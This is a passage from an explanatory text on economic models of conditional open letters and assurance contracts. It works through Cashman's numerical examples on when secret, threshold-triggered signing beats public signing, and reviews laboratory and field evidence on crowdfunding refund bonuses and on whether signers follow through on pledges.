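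Let e be the expressive benefit of having one's name on the published letter, L(y) the cost of being named in a group of size y, s the cost of signing and T the number of signatures needed for publication. L falls as the group grows. A supporter's payoffs from signing are

- open letter: e − L(y)
- conditional letter: e − L(y) − s if y is at least T, and −s if it is smaller.

The cost s covers the effort of proving who she is and making sure the administrator is honest. With an open letter, she receives e however few others sign, just as she does w, but with the conditional letter she receives e only when the letter is published.

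As in the boycott model, supporters have slightly inaccurate private estimates of how favourable conditions are. A supporter who is close to indifferent therefore treats every level of participation by the other undecided supporters, from none to all, as equally likely. She signs an open letter if e is at least the average of L over all the resulting group sizes. She signs the conditional letter if e is at least the average of L over only the sizes at which the letter appears, plus s divided by the probability that it appears.

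In one of Cashman's examples, 20% of a population will sign whatever happens and everyone else might, with L(y) = 1 − y. The group could be anywhere from 20% to 100% of the population, so the average cost of being named is 0.40, and supporters will sign an open letter only if their e is at least that high. A conditional letter that needs 70% appears in 37.5% of cases, and the average cost of being named in those cases is 0.15. A signing cost of 0.06 adds 0.06/0.375 = 0.16, so the conditional letter requires an e of only 0.31. Supporters with an e between 0.31 and 0.40 would sign the conditional letter but not the open one.

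A second example holds e at 0.4 and lets conditions, which Cashman calls the state, vary from 0 to 1. In better states, more people sign regardless of what others do, and more people are available to join them. The letter needs signatures from 60% of the population, and signing costs 0.02. Undecided supporters sign an open letter when the state is above 0.643 and a conditional one when it is above 0.618. At 0.618, a borderline supporter puts the chance of publication at 42%. If the letter is published, being named is worth about 0.047 more to her than silence, so her expected gain from signing equals the cost of 0.02.

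The gap between the two cutoffs is narrow, and Cashman chose the numbers to illustrate the theory rather than to match any real campaign. But at a state of 0.63, which is within the gap, an open letter would carry the names of 48% of the population and a conditional one 70%.

### Why the letter needs committed signers and a safe threshold

Cashman's result depends on a vanguard of people who will sign whatever the others do, and who can reach the threshold alone when the state is good enough. In the second example they can do so when the state is at least 0.83. Another supporter whose estimate of the state is above about 0.87 therefore finds signing worthwhile even if nobody else outside the vanguard signs. A supporter with a slightly lower estimate can expect some people to have seen better signs than she has and to sign, which makes signing worthwhile for her too. The same reasoning extends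 to estimates as low as 0.618. Without a vanguard of this size, a lone signer could never trigger publication but would still incur s, so everyone could stay out however favourable the conditions.

The threshold must also be high enough that, when the letter is published, no signer would rather have stayed anonymous. Otherwise an extra signature could make a signer worse off by triggering publication. Signing would then not always become more attractive as others joined, and the argument that selects a single cutoff would fail. Cashman's second example only just meets this requirement, since being named in a group of 60% lowers a signer's payoff by exactly 0.4, the same as e.

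The conditional letter loses its advantage in several situations. If a larger group is no safer than a small one, secrecy does not spare a signer enough to outweigh the signing cost s. If the vanguard has already reached the threshold, the condition only adds s. If the administrator publishes failed lists too, signers face the same exposure as with an open letter and are worse off by s. In the first example, a signing cost of about 0.094 would also be enough to remove the advantage.

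The conditional letter's advantage also depends on trust in the administrator, since a dishonest one could collect names to leak them. By Cashman's formula, supporters in the first example must be at least 96% sure that the administrator is honest. Otherwise, the conditional letter requires a larger e than the open one. A signer whose name leaks faces a cost of 0.8 because only the vanguard is alongside her, so a small chance of a leak outweighs a modest gain.

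The model also assumes that a supporter gets nothing from signing in secret. If she felt relief worth 0.03 at having put her name to what she believes, that alone would cover the signing cost in the second example. She would then sign even in states where the letter couldn't be published, and the group would not need a vanguard. If the threshold were too low to protect her, however, she would be like the woman who gets 1 from signing and may owe 50, and would sign only while publication seemed unlikely.

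### Which groups can form safely

Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, drops the assumption that undecided supporters all need the same protection. For example, one person has already signed a public letter criticising an employer, and four others would sign if it carried enough names, counting their own. The first needs two names, the second needs three, and the last two need five each.

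The first two can sign in turn, which brings the total to three. Signing then stops, because either of the last two would be only the fourth name. All five would be safe together, but they cannot safely get there by signing publicly one at a time. An administrator can collect the last two signatures in secret and publish them together. After that, a further supporter who needs six names can sign publicly without help.

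The last two could instead agree to sign publicly at noon, but if each has a 10% chance of failing to sign, the other has a 10% chance of signing without enough others. Cashman calculates that each should accept this risk only if the benefit of speaking is at least a tenth of the harm from being exposed. Larger groups can make the risk small, provided that the organisers expect more people than they need and that people's failures to sign are unrelated. A public call also leaves no secret list for anyone to leak.

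Collecting signatures secretly doesn't guarantee that people will sign. If supporters lose nothing by signing, they have no reason to abstain, but if they lose even a little, "nobody signs" becomes a stable equilibrium. Suppose each of the last two signers needed gains 1 from joint publication and loses 0.02 by signing. Each will sign only if she thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the other will.

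Luca Braghieri, Leonardo Bursztyn and Jan Fasnacht tested two of the assumptions behind these models in 2026. As Cashman describes their experiment, university students voted on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports, and the researchers varied whether each vote would carry the student's name. Some students could set the share of voters who had to agree with them before their vote became public. The results support the ideas that publicity discourages people from expressing controversial opinions and that people are more willing to be identified when more people agree with them.

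The students' thresholds counted everyone who agreed, including those whose votes stayed private, whereas in Cashman's models only named supporters protect one another. The experiment is therefore evidence that people care whether others join them, but not that they would trust a conditional letter enough to sign it.

### Evidence on conditional pledges

Laboratory experiments have tested conditional pledges of money more directly. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put people into groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each member, and members knew only their own value. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Campaigns lasted two minutes, and everyone could see the running total. If a project missed its target, pledges were refunded, and in some campaigns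 participants also received a bonus of 20% of what they had pledged.

Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin. Bonuses for pledges made in the first half raised the success rate by more than 50%. People kept contributing in the second half, when new pledges no longer earned a bonus, so the bonus wasn't their only reason to pledge. Cason and colleagues think that early pledges persuade people that the others will cooperate. In their theory, an early pledge shouldn't otherwise matter, because it brings the target closer but also leaves the person who made it with less to gain from pledging again.

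Bonuses for pledges made at any time also raised success rates, but they led to a rush of pledges at the end, and some of those campaigns narrowly failed. Someone hoping for the bonus has a reason to wait, because it is easier to judge at the last minute whether the campaign will miss its target. A 10% bonus was less effective than a 20% bonus. The extra successes could cover the cost of the scheme, including the bonuses paid when campaigns failed.

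Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a similar result for projects that could go ahead only if enough owners agreed to sell. An owner who held out while enough others sold could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for owners who agreed to sell when the sale fell through had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

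Refunds alone matter less when a contribution does some good even if the group misses its target. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, tested this in a game where every contribution helped a little and reaching a threshold brought an extra return. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Letting people decide afterwards whether to take their money back worked relatively poorly.

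In an online survey, Jacobson and Spraggon also found that people think refunds are good for donors but disapprove of donors who take advantage of a threshold, especially in a realistic charity setting. If people feel awkward about reclaiming a gift, an optional refund doesn't fully protect them. Automatic refunds avoid this because nobody has to ask.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* includes a pilot field experiment with assurance contracts that raise money from individuals to pay farmers for managing their land differently. Kickstarter reported in 2016 that 78% of projects that had raised more than a fifth of their goal went on to succeed. Early pledges may have attracted later ones, but good projects would attract both anyway.

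### Whether signers follow through

In the laboratory and on Kickstarter, people who pledge don't have to decide again whether to pay after the target is met, because the experimenter or the website collects the money. Strausz cites Mollick, who found little fraud among entrepreneurs who promise a product, and Thomas Hildebrand and colleagues, who found more serious problems where backers receive a financial return. Neither finding concerns backers who fail to pay.

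Publishing a letter also completes what the signers agreed to do, although they can still disown it. Cashman calculates how many extra signatures are needed if only the people who stand by the letter protect one another. Suppose 100 names are enough for safety, 40 signers are certain to stand firm and up to a quarter of the others might recant. The threshold should then be 120, because 40 plus three-quarters of the other 80 is 100.

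A conditional pledge to strike, boycott or give every year is different, because signers must still act after it takes effect. None of these experiments tested whether they do. The high rates of reneging on revocable pledges are a reason for caution, but making a pledge conditional could either raise or lower reneging. A signer may feel more bound if others agreed to act only because she did. People who signed because success looked unlikely, however, never wanted to act, so reneging should be most common when a pledge succeeds unexpectedly.

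An organiser who needs 100 people to act and expects 30% of signers to renege should set the threshold at 143 signatures. But a higher threshold is also less likely to be reached, which makes signing safer for people who don't intend to act.
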